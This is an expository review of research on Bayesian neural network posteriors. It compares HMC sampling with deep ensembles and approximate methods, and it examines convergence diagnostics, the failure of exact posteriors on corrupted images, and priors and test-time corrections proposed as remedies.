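The table gives each method's average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set and on the corrupted versions from the 2019 benchmark. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is the simplest method related to the noisy SGD sampler that Wenzel and colleagues used. The cyclical sampler adds momentum and a step size that repeatedly rises and falls.

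| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 70.9% | 18.7 |
| SGD, one network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 12.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 11.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 11.1 |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% | 10.5 |
| Cyclical sampler | 89.6% | 76.4% | 13.2 |

On ordinary images, one HMC chain was six percentage points more accurate than a single SGD network and about one point more accurate than the ensemble. HMC with all three chains also had the best accuracy and log-likelihood on both CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. On five small regression datasets, HMC matched or beat the alternatives in almost every comparison. On CIFAR-10, however, the ensemble and mean-field variational inference were the best calibrated, and every method except SGD was somewhat underconfident.

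These results show that the exact posterior can predict well, but its margin over SGD looks more useful than it is because the comparison lacked data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with SGD and augmentation that reached 92.2%, more than the average of 240 HMC networks.

HMC was also reasonably good at OOD detection. The score was the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, and a low score marked an image as unfamiliar. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, HMC's AUROC was 0.857 on CIFAR-100 images, negligibly higher than the deep ensemble's 0.853, and 0.881 on images of house numbers, modestly higher than the ensemble's 0.853.

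Two specialised detectors did much better on house numbers. ODIN, which modifies a trained network's softmax scores, reached 0.967, and the Mahalanobis method, which measures distance from the training classes, reached 0.991. On CIFAR-100, which resembles the training data more closely, ODIN scored 0.858 and the Mahalanobis method 0.882. Sampling the posterior took an enormous amount of computation and gave a detector slightly better than an ensemble but worse than a distance measure applied to an ordinary network.

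Surprisingly, HMC lost more accuracy on corrupted images than any other method in the table. It had started six points ahead of a single SGD network but ended up level with it. These averages combine mild and severe corruption, and under severe corruption the SGD network was better. In the most striking case, Izmailov and colleagues found that the BNN was 44% accurate on the most strongly pixelated images, while the MAP solution was 69% accurate. Results for calibration error under corruption were mixed, so HMC did not do worse on every measure.

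In the 2019 benchmark, variational inference and MC dropout often did better than a plain network. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* suggests that such improvements may be a sign that these methods approximate the posterior poorly.

### How close the other methods came to HMC

The researchers used agreement and total variation to measure how closely each method matched HMC. Agreement is the share of images on which two methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, averaged over the images. For example, predictions of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) have a total variation of 0.2. The first row of the table compares one HMC chain with the other two, which indicates how closely a method could be expected to match HMC.

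| Method | Agreement, ordinary | Total variation, ordinary | Agreement, corrupted | Total variation, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| SGD, one network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 |
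| Cyclical sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |

The deep ensemble was closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference on all four measures, and about as close as SGLD. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's view that an ensemble can approximate the Bayesian average better than some methods that people call Bayesian. The paper slightly overstates the ensemble's performance when it says that ensembles beat SGLD on ordinary images, since the total variation in its own table is 0.115 for the ensemble and 0.110 for SGLD.

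Agreement with HMC also partly reflects accuracy. SGD's accuracy on ordinary images was 6.2 percentage points lower than HMC's, so the two could have agreed on at most 93.8% of those images. The corresponding limits are 96.8% for variational inference and 98.9% for the ensemble. Measured agreement was too far below these limits for differences in accuracy to explain the whole ranking.

The figures only partly support the idea that approximating the posterior more closely reduces robustness. The cyclical sampler was closer to HMC than SGLD was, and it lost more accuracy on corrupted images. But the single SGD network was the furthest from HMC and hardly more accurate than HMC on those images. Averaging many networks helps under corruption whatever distribution they come from, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the distribution.

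### Did the chains sample the posterior?

All of this assumes that HMC ran long enough to sample the true posterior, and each CIFAR-10 chain had only 290 iterations. The usual check compares chains that started in different places. For $M$ chains of $N$ samples each, the researchers computed

$$\hat R = \frac{M+1}{M}\,\frac{\hat\sigma_+^2}{W} - \frac{N-1}{MN}$$

where $W$ is the average variance within a chain, and $\hat\sigma_+^2$ is approximately $W$ plus the variance of the chains' means. If the chains have the same mean, $\hat R$ is about 1. If three chains each have a variance of 1 but their means are −3, 0 and 3, $\hat\sigma_+^2$ is about 10 and $\hat R$ is about 13.

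The researchers computed this value for every weight and for every class probability on the test set. It was below 1.1 for about 91% of the probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews. Most weights also had low values, but the highest on CIFAR-10 were around 60. For those weights, the chains' means differed by several times the spread within a chain, so the chains were clearly sampling from different distributions.

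The threshold of 1.1 is stricter than it looks. Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, takes the square root of a variance ratio and the formula above does not, so with three chains, 1.1 on the paper's scale corresponds to about 1.04 on Stan's. A statistician overlooked this difference in *HMC for Bayesian neural networks?*, a thread on Stan's forum, when objecting that 1.1 is loose compared with the 1.01 that specialists now recommend and the 1.05 in Stan's documentation for R. The paper's threshold is still looser than 1.01, yet 9% of the CIFAR-10 probabilities failed the test.

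Two chains can have very different weights and still make identical predictions, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. Matthew Hoffman, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote in the Stan thread that if such swaps were the only problem, the weights would fail the test but every prediction would pass. He added that this does not quite seem to be the case.

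Low values for most of the weights are weak evidence too. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* illustrates why with a network that has one input, one output and $K$ linear hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k v_k\, x$$

Suppose the data fix the slope, so that $\sum_k u_k v_k = \beta$. Then the covariance between $u_k$ and $v_k$ is $\beta/K$. For a slope of 1, this covariance falls from 1 with one unit to 0.01 with a hundred, and each weight's variance approaches its prior variance. In a wide network, individual weights can therefore look like independent draws from the prior even though the data determine the function exactly. Two chains could have matching distributions for nearly every weight and still sample different functions.

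### Missing regions

Good mixing in predictions does not prove that the chains covered the posterior. The posterior is a distribution over weights, so a function's share of it depends on the volume of weight space that produces that function. Simple functions may occupy much larger regions than complicated ones. Critics argue that the chains may have spent too little time in these large regions, and that the functions they sampled instead would generalise worse.

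Suppose simple functions make up 99% of the posterior and give the correct label of a noisy image a probability of 0.95, while all other functions give it 0.55. The true Bayesian average is 0.946. If every chain spends only half its time on simple functions, each will give an average of 0.75. Because these averages match, $\hat R$ is close to 1, even though each is about 0.2 too low.

HMC's acceptance test limits how this error could arise. The test makes crossings between two regions equally frequent in both directions, so a chain that moves freely between them will spend time in each in proportion to its probability. For the error to occur, crossings would have to be rare, or the chains would have to miss the large regions altogether. The high $\hat R$ values for some weights make rare crossings plausible.

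The sampled networks did better than ordinary ones on familiar images and worse only under shift, though some versions of this criticism say they generalised worse overall. The argument about mixing doesn't depend on that mistake, but the good results on familiar images count somewhat against that argument. If the chains had mostly missed the functions that generalise well, performance on those images would probably have suffered too.

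Redundancy in large networks may make crossings easier than one would expect. Take a ReLU unit with incoming weights $a$ and outgoing weight $c$, next to an unused unit whose weights are all zero. For any share $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the first unit can keep the weights $\sqrt{\rho}\,a$ and $\sqrt{\rho}\,c$ while the second takes $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,a$ and $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,c$. Their combined output is

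$$\rho\, c\max(0, a^\top x) + (1-\rho)\, c\max(0, a^\top x) = c\max(0, a^\top x)$$

The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, so a Gaussian prior gives every share the same density. As $\rho$ goes from 1 to 0, the two units exchange roles without the posterior density falling. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* proves a general form of this for networks with more units than they need. In its experiments, which used up to 10 million samples, such networks had less fragmented posteriors. This makes successful sampling more plausible, but the argument only covers different weights that compute the same function. It could still be hard for a sampler to move between regions with different functions.

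The evidence for convergence is also weakest on corrupted images, where the surprising result occurred. The researchers calculated $\hat R$ on ordinary test images. On corrupted ones, a chain agreed with the other two on only 86% of labels, compared with 94% on ordinary images, so 240 samples determined the predictions less precisely. Yet the chains' accuracy on corrupted images varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. Imperfect mixing between these chains therefore can't explain the low accuracy, although a region of the posterior that all three missed still could.

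The corruption failure has another explanation that does not depend on mixing. The training images leave some weights unconstrained, and the exact posterior keeps those weights random. This makes the result more credible than the convergence tests alone would. Hoffman wrote that he was "still not sure that anyone (including us)" had drawn an unbiased sample from the posterior of a finite-width BNN, though he found HMC much less hopeless than he had expected.

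### Samplers that need less computation

Later work has made sampling possible with far less computation, mostly by giving up some of the properties that made HMC a reference method. One change is to start each chain from a trained network instead of random weights. Another is to run many chains from different trained networks, which produces a Bayesian deep ensemble. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) describes this as an effective way to handle a posterior with many peaks.

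In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) combined this approach with a sampler that keeps the particle's total energy constant instead of changing it by drawing a new random momentum at each iteration. They acknowledged that existing samplers still struggled to move between the peaks of a BNN posterior and that sampling took much longer than ordinary training, even for small networks.

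A year later, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* that the computational objection is out of date. They say that sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the training that produced that point, when it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. Training and sampling a chain would then take roughly twice as long as training a single network. On a small regression problem, using a network with three layers of 16 units, one chain of 1,000 samples predicted about as well as an ensemble of 35 networks and took less time.

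They also collect results from larger networks. On CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, a sampler that uses small batches reached 91% accuracy and a deep ensemble reached 90%. The sampler's average log-likelihood was also better (−0.26 against −0.30). With a vision transformer of 22 million weights on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, both methods were 77% accurate, but the sampler again had the better log-likelihood (−0.77 against −0.99). Another sampler, on a network of 73 million weights, had a log-likelihood of −0.31, compared with −0.56 for a single network made by averaging weights along the training path.

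These samplers usually leave out the acceptance test. Sommer and Rügamer argue that with many weights the test rejects so many moves that the chain yields few useful samples, and that a poor starting point or too few samples causes larger errors than the numerical steps do. Leaving out the test is sensible when the goal is good predictions, but it makes the samples less useful for studying the exact posterior, because nothing removes the error from the numerical steps or the small batches.

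Starting from trained networks raises a similar problem, because a chain that stays near its starting point samples the posterior around a solution that SGD found. The starting points therefore largely determine which regions the ensemble covers and how much weight each receives. Kobialka et al. (2025), in *Approximate Posteriors in Neural Networks*, argue that this local behaviour is not inherently a disadvantage. That may be true for prediction, but SGD does not choose regions in proportion to their posterior probability. Sommer and Rügamer themselves list two core problems still to solve, exploring the posterior adequately and compressing the samples. Compression matters because a user has to store and run all the sampled networks to make a prediction.

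Good scores also cannot establish that a sampler is faithful to the posterior, as SGLD's results on corrupted images showed. Pituk, Shirvaikar and Rainforth (2025), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave Like Bayesian Models?*, used a different kind of test. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in two parts, because the posterior from the first part serves as the prior for the second:

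$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}_1, \mathcal{D}_2) \propto p(\mathcal{D}_2 \mid w)\; p(w \mid \mathcal{D}_1)$$

They tested common methods for this and related properties on artificial regression problems and real images. Variational inference, Laplace approximations, SWAG and SGLD all updated inconsistently and forgot earlier data when it arrived in stages. SGLD's fairly close match to HMC on CIFAR-10 therefore does not make it a safe substitute in tasks where a model has to keep learning.

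Bayesian ensembles do not always improve predictions on familiar data either. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) found in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* that ensembles of BNNs beat ordinary deep ensembles on OOD measures but did worse on data like the training set. Sommer and Rügamer report gains on familiar images, but the image results they collect do not include corrupted images, so a user who expects blur or sensor noise would have to test those conditions separately.

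## Why accurate posteriors fail on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues attribute HMC's large losses on corrupted images to weights that the training images don't constrain. These weights begin to disturb the predictions when a corruption changes the inputs they multiply, so the losses can occur even without a sampling error.

### Pixels that are always black

The digits in MNIST sit in the middle of the picture, so many pixels near the border are black, with a value of 0, in every training image. Let $w_i$ be the weight from one such pixel to a unit in the first hidden layer. During training the network always multiplies $w_i$ by 0, so the likelihood depends only on the other weights, $w_{\text{rest}}$. If the prior makes $w_i$ independent of the others, Bayes' rule gives

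$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid w_{\text{rest}})\; p(w_{\text{rest}})\; p(w_i)$$

The factor for $w_i$ is still its prior, so the posterior for this weight equals the prior, no matter how many images the training set contains. The MAP solution maximises the same product, so it sets $w_i$ to the value with the highest prior density, which is 0 for a Gaussian centred on zero.

Suppose there are a hundred such pixels, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and at test time noise with a standard deviation of 1 reaches every pixel. The hundred pixels then add noise to each hidden unit's input with variance

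$$100 \times 0.1^2 \times 1^2 = 1$$

and so a standard deviation of 1. With the MAP weights, these pixels add nothing.

One might expect the disturbance to cancel when the Bayesian average combines many networks, since the random weights are as often positive as negative. It would cancel if the network were linear. In Bayesian linear regression with a zero-mean prior, the average prediction stays equal to the MAP prediction and only the variance grows, which is what people hope for from a Bayesian model. But a ReLU unit cuts off negative values. If its input was 0 before the corruption and is now a standard Gaussian $z$, its average output is

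$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, z)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4$$

instead of 0. Units far from the threshold change less. An input of 2 gives an average output of 2.01, and an input of −2 gives 0.01. The next layer learned its weights from undisturbed outputs, so a systematic rise in many units can change the scores for the classes.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that if one of these pixels becomes bright enough in a ReLU network's input, the class that a sampled network predicts depends only on that network's weights, not on the rest of the image. The proof assumes that the other weights are bounded and excludes near-ties between classes.

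### Any linear dependence among the inputs

Constant pixels would be easy to remove before training, but the argument covers every fixed linear relation among the inputs. Suppose that all training images satisfy

$$\sum_j c_j x_j = c_0$$

for some constants whose squares, including $c_0^2$, add up to 1. Suppose also that a hidden unit's weights $w_j$ and bias $b$ have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Then the combination

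$$\sum_j c_j w_j - c_0 b$$

keeps its prior distribution after training, and the MAP solution sets it to zero. To see why, treat the bias as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. Then rotate the coordinates so that this combination becomes a single weight. Independent Gaussians of equal width stay independent and equally wide under a rotation, and the input that belongs to the new weight is 0 in every training image. The argument for black pixels then applies unchanged.

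For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have equal brightness in the training images, the data can determine only the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2$. Noise that raises the first pixel by 1 and lowers the second by 1 changes the unit's input by $w_1 - w_2$. With a prior standard deviation of $s = 0.1$ for each weight, this change has a standard deviation of 0.14 under the exact posterior but is 0 in the MAP solution.

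The relation does not have to hold exactly to cause trouble. In linear regression with noise variance 1 and $n$ examples, a weight along a direction in which the inputs have variance $v$ has a posterior standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/s^2 + n v}}$$

With $s = 0.1$ and 50,000 examples, the weight's standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.0045 if the input's standard deviation is 1, but only to 0.098 if it is 0.01. The weight for a direction in which the training images hardly vary therefore stays almost as random as the weight for a direction in which they are constant.

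The result takes a slightly different form for convolutional networks, because each filter slides across the image and its weights aren't tied to fixed pixels. A black border alone is therefore harmless. The first layer acts on small patches, five by five pixels in these experiments, and the result holds if all patches from all training images satisfy the same linear relation. This helps predict which corruptions do damage. Moving a digit sideways leaves the patches mostly unchanged, while random noise adds variation in every direction.

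Deeper layers can have the same problem. If a hidden unit outputs 0 for every training image, the weights leading out of it have no effect on the likelihood. But if a corruption activates the unit, those weights affect the prediction.

Very small training sets leave many directions unused. Fifty digits of 784 pixels each span at most 50 dimensions, so at least 734 are unconstrained. On ordinary test digits, a network sampled with HMC was 53.4% accurate after training on 50 examples, compared with 66.4% for MAP. With 1,000 examples, HMC reached 90.3% and MAP 90.2%. Raina and Schmah's favourable results for small training sets are compatible with this, since their smallest set had 500 digits.

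### Tests with small networks

Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC with a MAP solution and an ensemble of ten networks. They used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units and a small convolutional network, both trained without data augmentation. The table gives the fully connected network's accuracy on MNIST and on some corrupted versions of its test set. The paper's table labels the first set of results "CIFAR-10", but the text describes digits.

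| Test images | MAP | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original digits | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed size | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

On the original digits, the methods' accuracies are within a percentage point of each other. HMC falls 27 points behind MAP when noise is added and 28 points behind when the images are brightened. Both corruptions change the border pixels. The gap is smaller when the digits are blurred or resized. The small number of samples cannot explain the gap. The main experiments used 90 samples from one chain, but increasing the number from 100 to 1,200 raised accuracy on the brighter digits only from 22.3% to 23.4%.

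In a more direct test, the researchers added noise only along the 50 directions in which the training digits vary most or the 50 in which they vary least. MAP and HMC coped about equally well with noise along the high-variance directions, but along the low-variance directions MAP was very robust and HMC was not. Consistent with the theory, the distribution of HMC's sampled weights along the low-variance directions was almost identical to the prior, while the MAP weights were close to zero.

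Convolutional BNNs also had problems. With a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, the BNN did no better than guessing on brighter and foggy digits, while the ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, all versions of the convolutional BNN trained on MNIST were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than MAP and the ensemble, although the fully connected networks were all about equally accurate.

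On CIFAR-10, HMC did better than MAP and the ensemble on ordinary images but worse than MAP on every kind of added noise. The large ResNet-20 had shown a similar pattern, including its failure on pixelated images. Under the milder shift to STL-10, a photograph dataset that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, the BNNs did better than MAP but clearly worse than the ensemble.

Unused weights explain only part of this. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes the output of a convolutional filter by $c$ times the sum of its weights. If the 25 weights of a five-by-five filter have a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. The brightness corruption raises the average input by 1.44 standard deviations, so the resulting shift in a filter's outputs has a standard deviation of 0.72. Under the Laplace prior that the researchers chose for MNIST, the shift has a standard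 deviation of 4.2. A large negative shift makes the following ReLU units output 0 everywhere.

These figures describe the filters before training. Training can narrow them, because digits contain both dark and bright patches, which provide information about the sum. The convolutional network's collapse under brightness and fog is the most striking result in the study, but it therefore supports the linear-dependence theory less strongly than the tests with noise do.

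Izmailov and colleagues argue that a good model should not be uncertain about an image that is still easy to recognise, so uncertainty does not excuse the BNNs' low accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the BNNs' log-likelihood and calibration were better than MAP's on average, but under strong corruption they were much worse than the ensemble's. Under impulse noise and pixelation at full strength, they were also worse than MAP's.

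The prior arguably causes this failure more than averaging does. A Gaussian prior with the same width for every weight assumes that border pixels matter as much as central ones. The training data provide no evidence against this assumption, so it carries over into the posterior. MAP estimation uses the same prior and avoids the problem only because that prior happens to peak at zero.

### Why approximations close to MAP escape

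Each member of a deep ensemble is roughly a MAP solution with unused weights near zero, so averaging the members cannot restore the missing randomness. SWAG builds its Gaussian from weights collected late in training, when weight decay has already made the unused ones small and nearly constant. MC dropout also starts from an approximate MAP solution, and switching off units cannot make a weight of zero respond to a border pixel.

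Dropout is robust here for the same reason that it can miss important changes in the input. As in Gal's linear regression example, a weight of 0 keeps noise in a border pixel from affecting the prediction, but it would also hide a change that mattered.

Experiments with ordinary training support this account. Without weight decay, gradients never move the unused weights, so these weights stay at their random starting values. Izmailov and colleagues found that SGD without weight decay was still fairly robust when the starting weights were small, but accuracy fell on most corruptions when they were larger. A single network thus becomes vulnerable if its unused weights are large enough, and a method that leaves these weights small can be robust even if it represents the posterior poorly.

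Variational inference falls between MAP and the exact posterior, and where it falls depends on the family of distributions. A Gaussian that can represent any correlation between weights reproduces the prior exactly along an unused direction, so its optimum has the same problem as HMC. A mean-field Gaussian also reproduces the prior for a black pixel, because that direction involves only one weight per unit.

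For other dependencies, the mean-field assumption removes much of the exact posterior's uncertainty. Take the two equal pixels again, in a linear model with 9,900 observations in which both pixels are 1 and the noise variance is 1. The exact posterior determines $w_1 + w_2$ closely but leaves $w_1 - w_2$ with a standard deviation of 0.14. Independent Gaussians can keep the sum precise only if both are narrow. The best mean-field approximation gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.01, so the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.014. The approximation is ten times as stable against noise that separates the pixels because it misses most of the real uncertainty. Foong and colleagues found that the same inability to represent correlations removed the uncertainty in the gap between two groups of data.

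The table fits this explanation under noise, where mean-field variational inference does much better than HMC but worse than MAP. But mean-field variational inference beats MAP on three of the six corruptions, which closeness to MAP cannot explain.

Noise during training may provide some of the extra robustness. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (*Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, 2022) studied networks that, like those with MC dropout, have random noise on their hidden units but a single setting of the weights. They argue that the noise acts like a varied set of corruptions, so the network learns to give the right answer despite them. In a test on CIFAR-10, a network that started with more noise had a better log-likelihood on clean images and at every level of corruption.

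Trinh and colleagues therefore added a reward for broad noise. For the noise variables, this is equivalent to a temperature above 1, the opposite of a cold posterior. They present the method as Bayesian, but the weights remain a MAP solution.

Laplace approximations that restrict their randomness to a small subspace around a trained network also tend to stay close to that network. In *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025), five versions had negative log-likelihoods between 0.293 and 0.350 on foggy images, compared with 0.291 for the single network. But averaging around a trained network can still help considerably. On images reduced to edges, the five versions ranged from 1.33 to 2.77, compared with 2.78 for the single network.

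MC dropout, ensembles and similar methods can work well on corrupted images. But their success in the 2019 benchmark and later comparisons is not evidence that averaging over the true posterior would work as well, because these methods leave out the randomness that makes the true posterior fail.

### A prior that follows the data

If the prior causes the problem, a different prior might fix it. Izmailov and colleagues propose giving the weights into each first-layer unit a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and covariance

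$$\alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs after centring, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. They call it EmpCov, for empirical covariance. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $v$, the weights have prior variance $\alpha v + \epsilon$. For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the patches. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

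A black pixel has no variance, so its weight gets a prior variance of $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the weight's standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The hundred pixels in the example then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, and the ReLU unit's average output is 0.04 instead of 0.4.

The new prior improved the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 across most corruptions, especially noise. It made them competitive with deep ensembles, including on house numbers and STL-10. On CIFAR-10, the BNN with this prior was the only one that consistently matched the ensemble's log-likelihood and calibration.

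The convolutional network on MNIST benefited less. Its accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, but improved little on brighter or foggy digits and fell slightly on striped ones. This fits the explanation that the sum of the filter weights causes the trouble there. A second prior, which pulls that sum towards zero, greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog but did not help with Gaussian noise.

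On CIFAR-10 images with reduced contrast, the BNN with the data-covariance prior remained worse than MAP. This is probably because lower contrast mainly shrinks existing variation instead of adding variation along unused directions, so the prior does not help.

The new prior can also favour the wrong features. In one test, ten pixels revealed the class in the training digits but not in the test digits. These pixels varied strongly, so the prior allowed them large weights. The fully connected BNN's accuracy was 87.0% with this prior, compared with 90.8% with the ordinary Gaussian prior.

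Zellner's g-prior, from 1986, makes the opposite assumption to EmpCov. As Wang and Aitchison (2022) point out in *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*, it uses the inverse of the input covariance. It gives larger weights to directions with little variation, so that every direction has a similar influence on the output. Ignoring $\epsilon$, an input with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically contributes a hundredth as much as one with a standard deviation of 1 under EmpCov, but the same amount under the g-prior. Wang and Aitchison suspect that EmpCov suits images, where low-variance directions are probably uninformative, and that the g-prior suits measurements on very different scales. In a medical dataset, for example, a blood value that barely varies among the training patients could be the one that matters in a new patient.

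Changing only the shape of the prior does not help in the same way. The proof for black pixels works for any prior under which the weight is independent of the other parameters, so the unused weights are still random under the posterior when the prior is heavy-tailed. The Laplace prior used on MNIST has a standard deviation of 0.58, so in the example it would add noise with a standard deviation of 5.8. Student-t priors, also heavy-tailed, matched or beat MAP when digits were shifted, rotated or resized, but still did much worse under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.

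Cold posteriors address part of the problem. In the example, a temperature of 0.01 reduces the noise from 1 to 0.1. Cooling improved accuracy under several kinds of image noise. However, it also narrows the posterior over the weights that the data do inform, which reduces the differences between networks that make averaging useful. On MNIST, cooling made results worse for brighter and striped digits and did not significantly improve them on average. On CIFAR-10, it considerably reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

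### Remedies after 2021

Later researchers have mostly accepted the explanation but disputed whether the remedy goes far enough. Seligmann and colleagues, for instance, acknowledge problems with certain types of covariate shift but still expect Bayesian averaging to improve calibration and accuracy.

*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (2023) applied EmpCov to ensembles of larger networks, ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The ensembles became more robust to most of 19 corruptions but less robust to reduced contrast and five kinds of blur. The failure on contrast reappeared with another architecture and without HMC. Ensemble members already ignore directions in which the training data don't vary, so EmpCov probably improved robustness by also shrinking weights along directions in which the data vary a little.

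Wang and Aitchison object that EmpCov only brought BNNs level with deep ensembles and that it acts on the first layer alone. Their method, ShiftMatch, leaves the trained network unchanged and corrects the test data instead. For a single feature with training mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and test mean $m^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma^*$, it replaces the value $x$ with

$$\frac{x - m^*}{\sigma^*}\,\sigma + m$$

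A border pixel that never varies in training has $\sigma = 0$, so the correction removes all of its noise. The full method also matches the correlations between neighbouring positions and repeats the correction at every layer. Correcting only the input images worked much less well, which suggests that the problem extends beyond the first layer.

ShiftMatch was applied to the HMC samples from the large ResNet-20 study without any new training. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on the most strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Test-time batch normalisation is a simpler correction that matches only the mean and variance of each channel.

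| Method | Gain from test-time batch normalisation | Gain from ShiftMatch |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, one network | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| HMC | 21.9 | 24.6 |

HMC gained about twice as much from ShiftMatch as the other methods did, as one would expect if unfamiliar input statistics harm it more. Wang and Aitchison describe HMC with ShiftMatch as perhaps the first Bayesian method to convincingly outperform plain deep ensembles. But the ensemble performed very similarly once it also used ShiftMatch, so the advantage came from ShiftMatch and not from the exact posterior.

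Unlike EmpCov, ShiftMatch needs a batch of test images with similar corruption to estimate $m^*$ and $\sigma^*$, so it doesn't suit a camera that has to classify a single foggy picture. It helped less when half the images in the batch were clean. It also did poorly when digits had moved sideways, because matching these statistics cannot move them back.

Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, respond differently to the same gap in the training data. Suppose one input to a logistic regression is always 1 during training. The data then determine the sum of its coefficient and the intercept, but not how to divide that sum between them. EmpCov, applied to centred inputs, would make the coefficient small, so a new value of this input would change the prediction little. Slavutsky and Blei instead let the prior depend on the new input, so that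 an unfamiliar value makes the prediction more uncertain. To train the method without examples of the shift, they draw small random samples from the training set, some of which differ noticeably from the full set.

In their CIFAR-10 test, 10% of the 5,000 training images and 90% of the test images were corrupted. For two kinds of blur and for reduced contrast, the method was more accurate than three rivals that base uncertainty on distance from the training data. This problem is easier than the one HMC failed, because the network was trained on some corrupted images. They did not compare the method with HMC or EmpCov. For photographs they report only accuracy, so the evidence that the method's uncertainty rises where it should comes from small artificial datasets.

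## Whether an exact posterior detects unfamiliar inputs

Using a BNN to detect unfamiliar inputs assumes that the networks in its posterior disagree on those inputs. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, asked whether exact inference produces this disagreement. D'Angelo and Henning expanded the argument in a longer paper the same year.

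Both papers use a thought experiment about a model that contains just two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. If the data come from $g$, they soon rule out $h$, leaving almost no uncertainty about the function at any input. Suppose $g$ is always 0, $h$ is always 1, the noise variance is 1, and both functions are equally likely beforehand. After 20 observations that average 0, the odds in favour of $g$ are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. The posterior standard deviation of the function's value is then about 0.007 at every input, however far it is from the data.

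A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so this example proves only that Bayes' rule does not guarantee disagreement. In a real network, disagreement depends on which functions fit the training data and how probable they were under the prior.

### Exact inference in infinitely wide networks

D'Angelo and Henning studied networks with infinitely wide hidden layers to rule out approximation errors. Under the prior, the output of a hidden layer with $H$ units is a sum of $H$ random terms. If the variance of each outgoing weight is proportional to $1/H$, the sum approaches a Gaussian as $H$ grows, by the central limit theorem. The outputs at any set of inputs are then jointly Gaussian, so the network is a Gaussian process. Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and two papers extended it to deeper networks in 2018.

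A Gaussian process with mean zero depends only on its kernel $k(x, x')$, the prior covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$. The activation function and the variances of the weights and biases determine the kernel. For regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance has an exact formula:

$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, \mathbf{k}(x)$$

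Here $\mathbf{k}(x)$ holds the covariances between $x$ and each training input, and $K$ holds those among the training inputs. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the training data. The formula does not include the training labels, so with a fixed kernel and noise level, random labels would produce the same variance.

With a single training point $x_1$, the formula becomes

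$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1) + \sigma^2}$$

With $x_1 = 3$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 1, $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, gives a variance of $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$ at $x = 3$. At $x = 0$, the covariance with the training point is only 0.011, so the variance is 0.9999.

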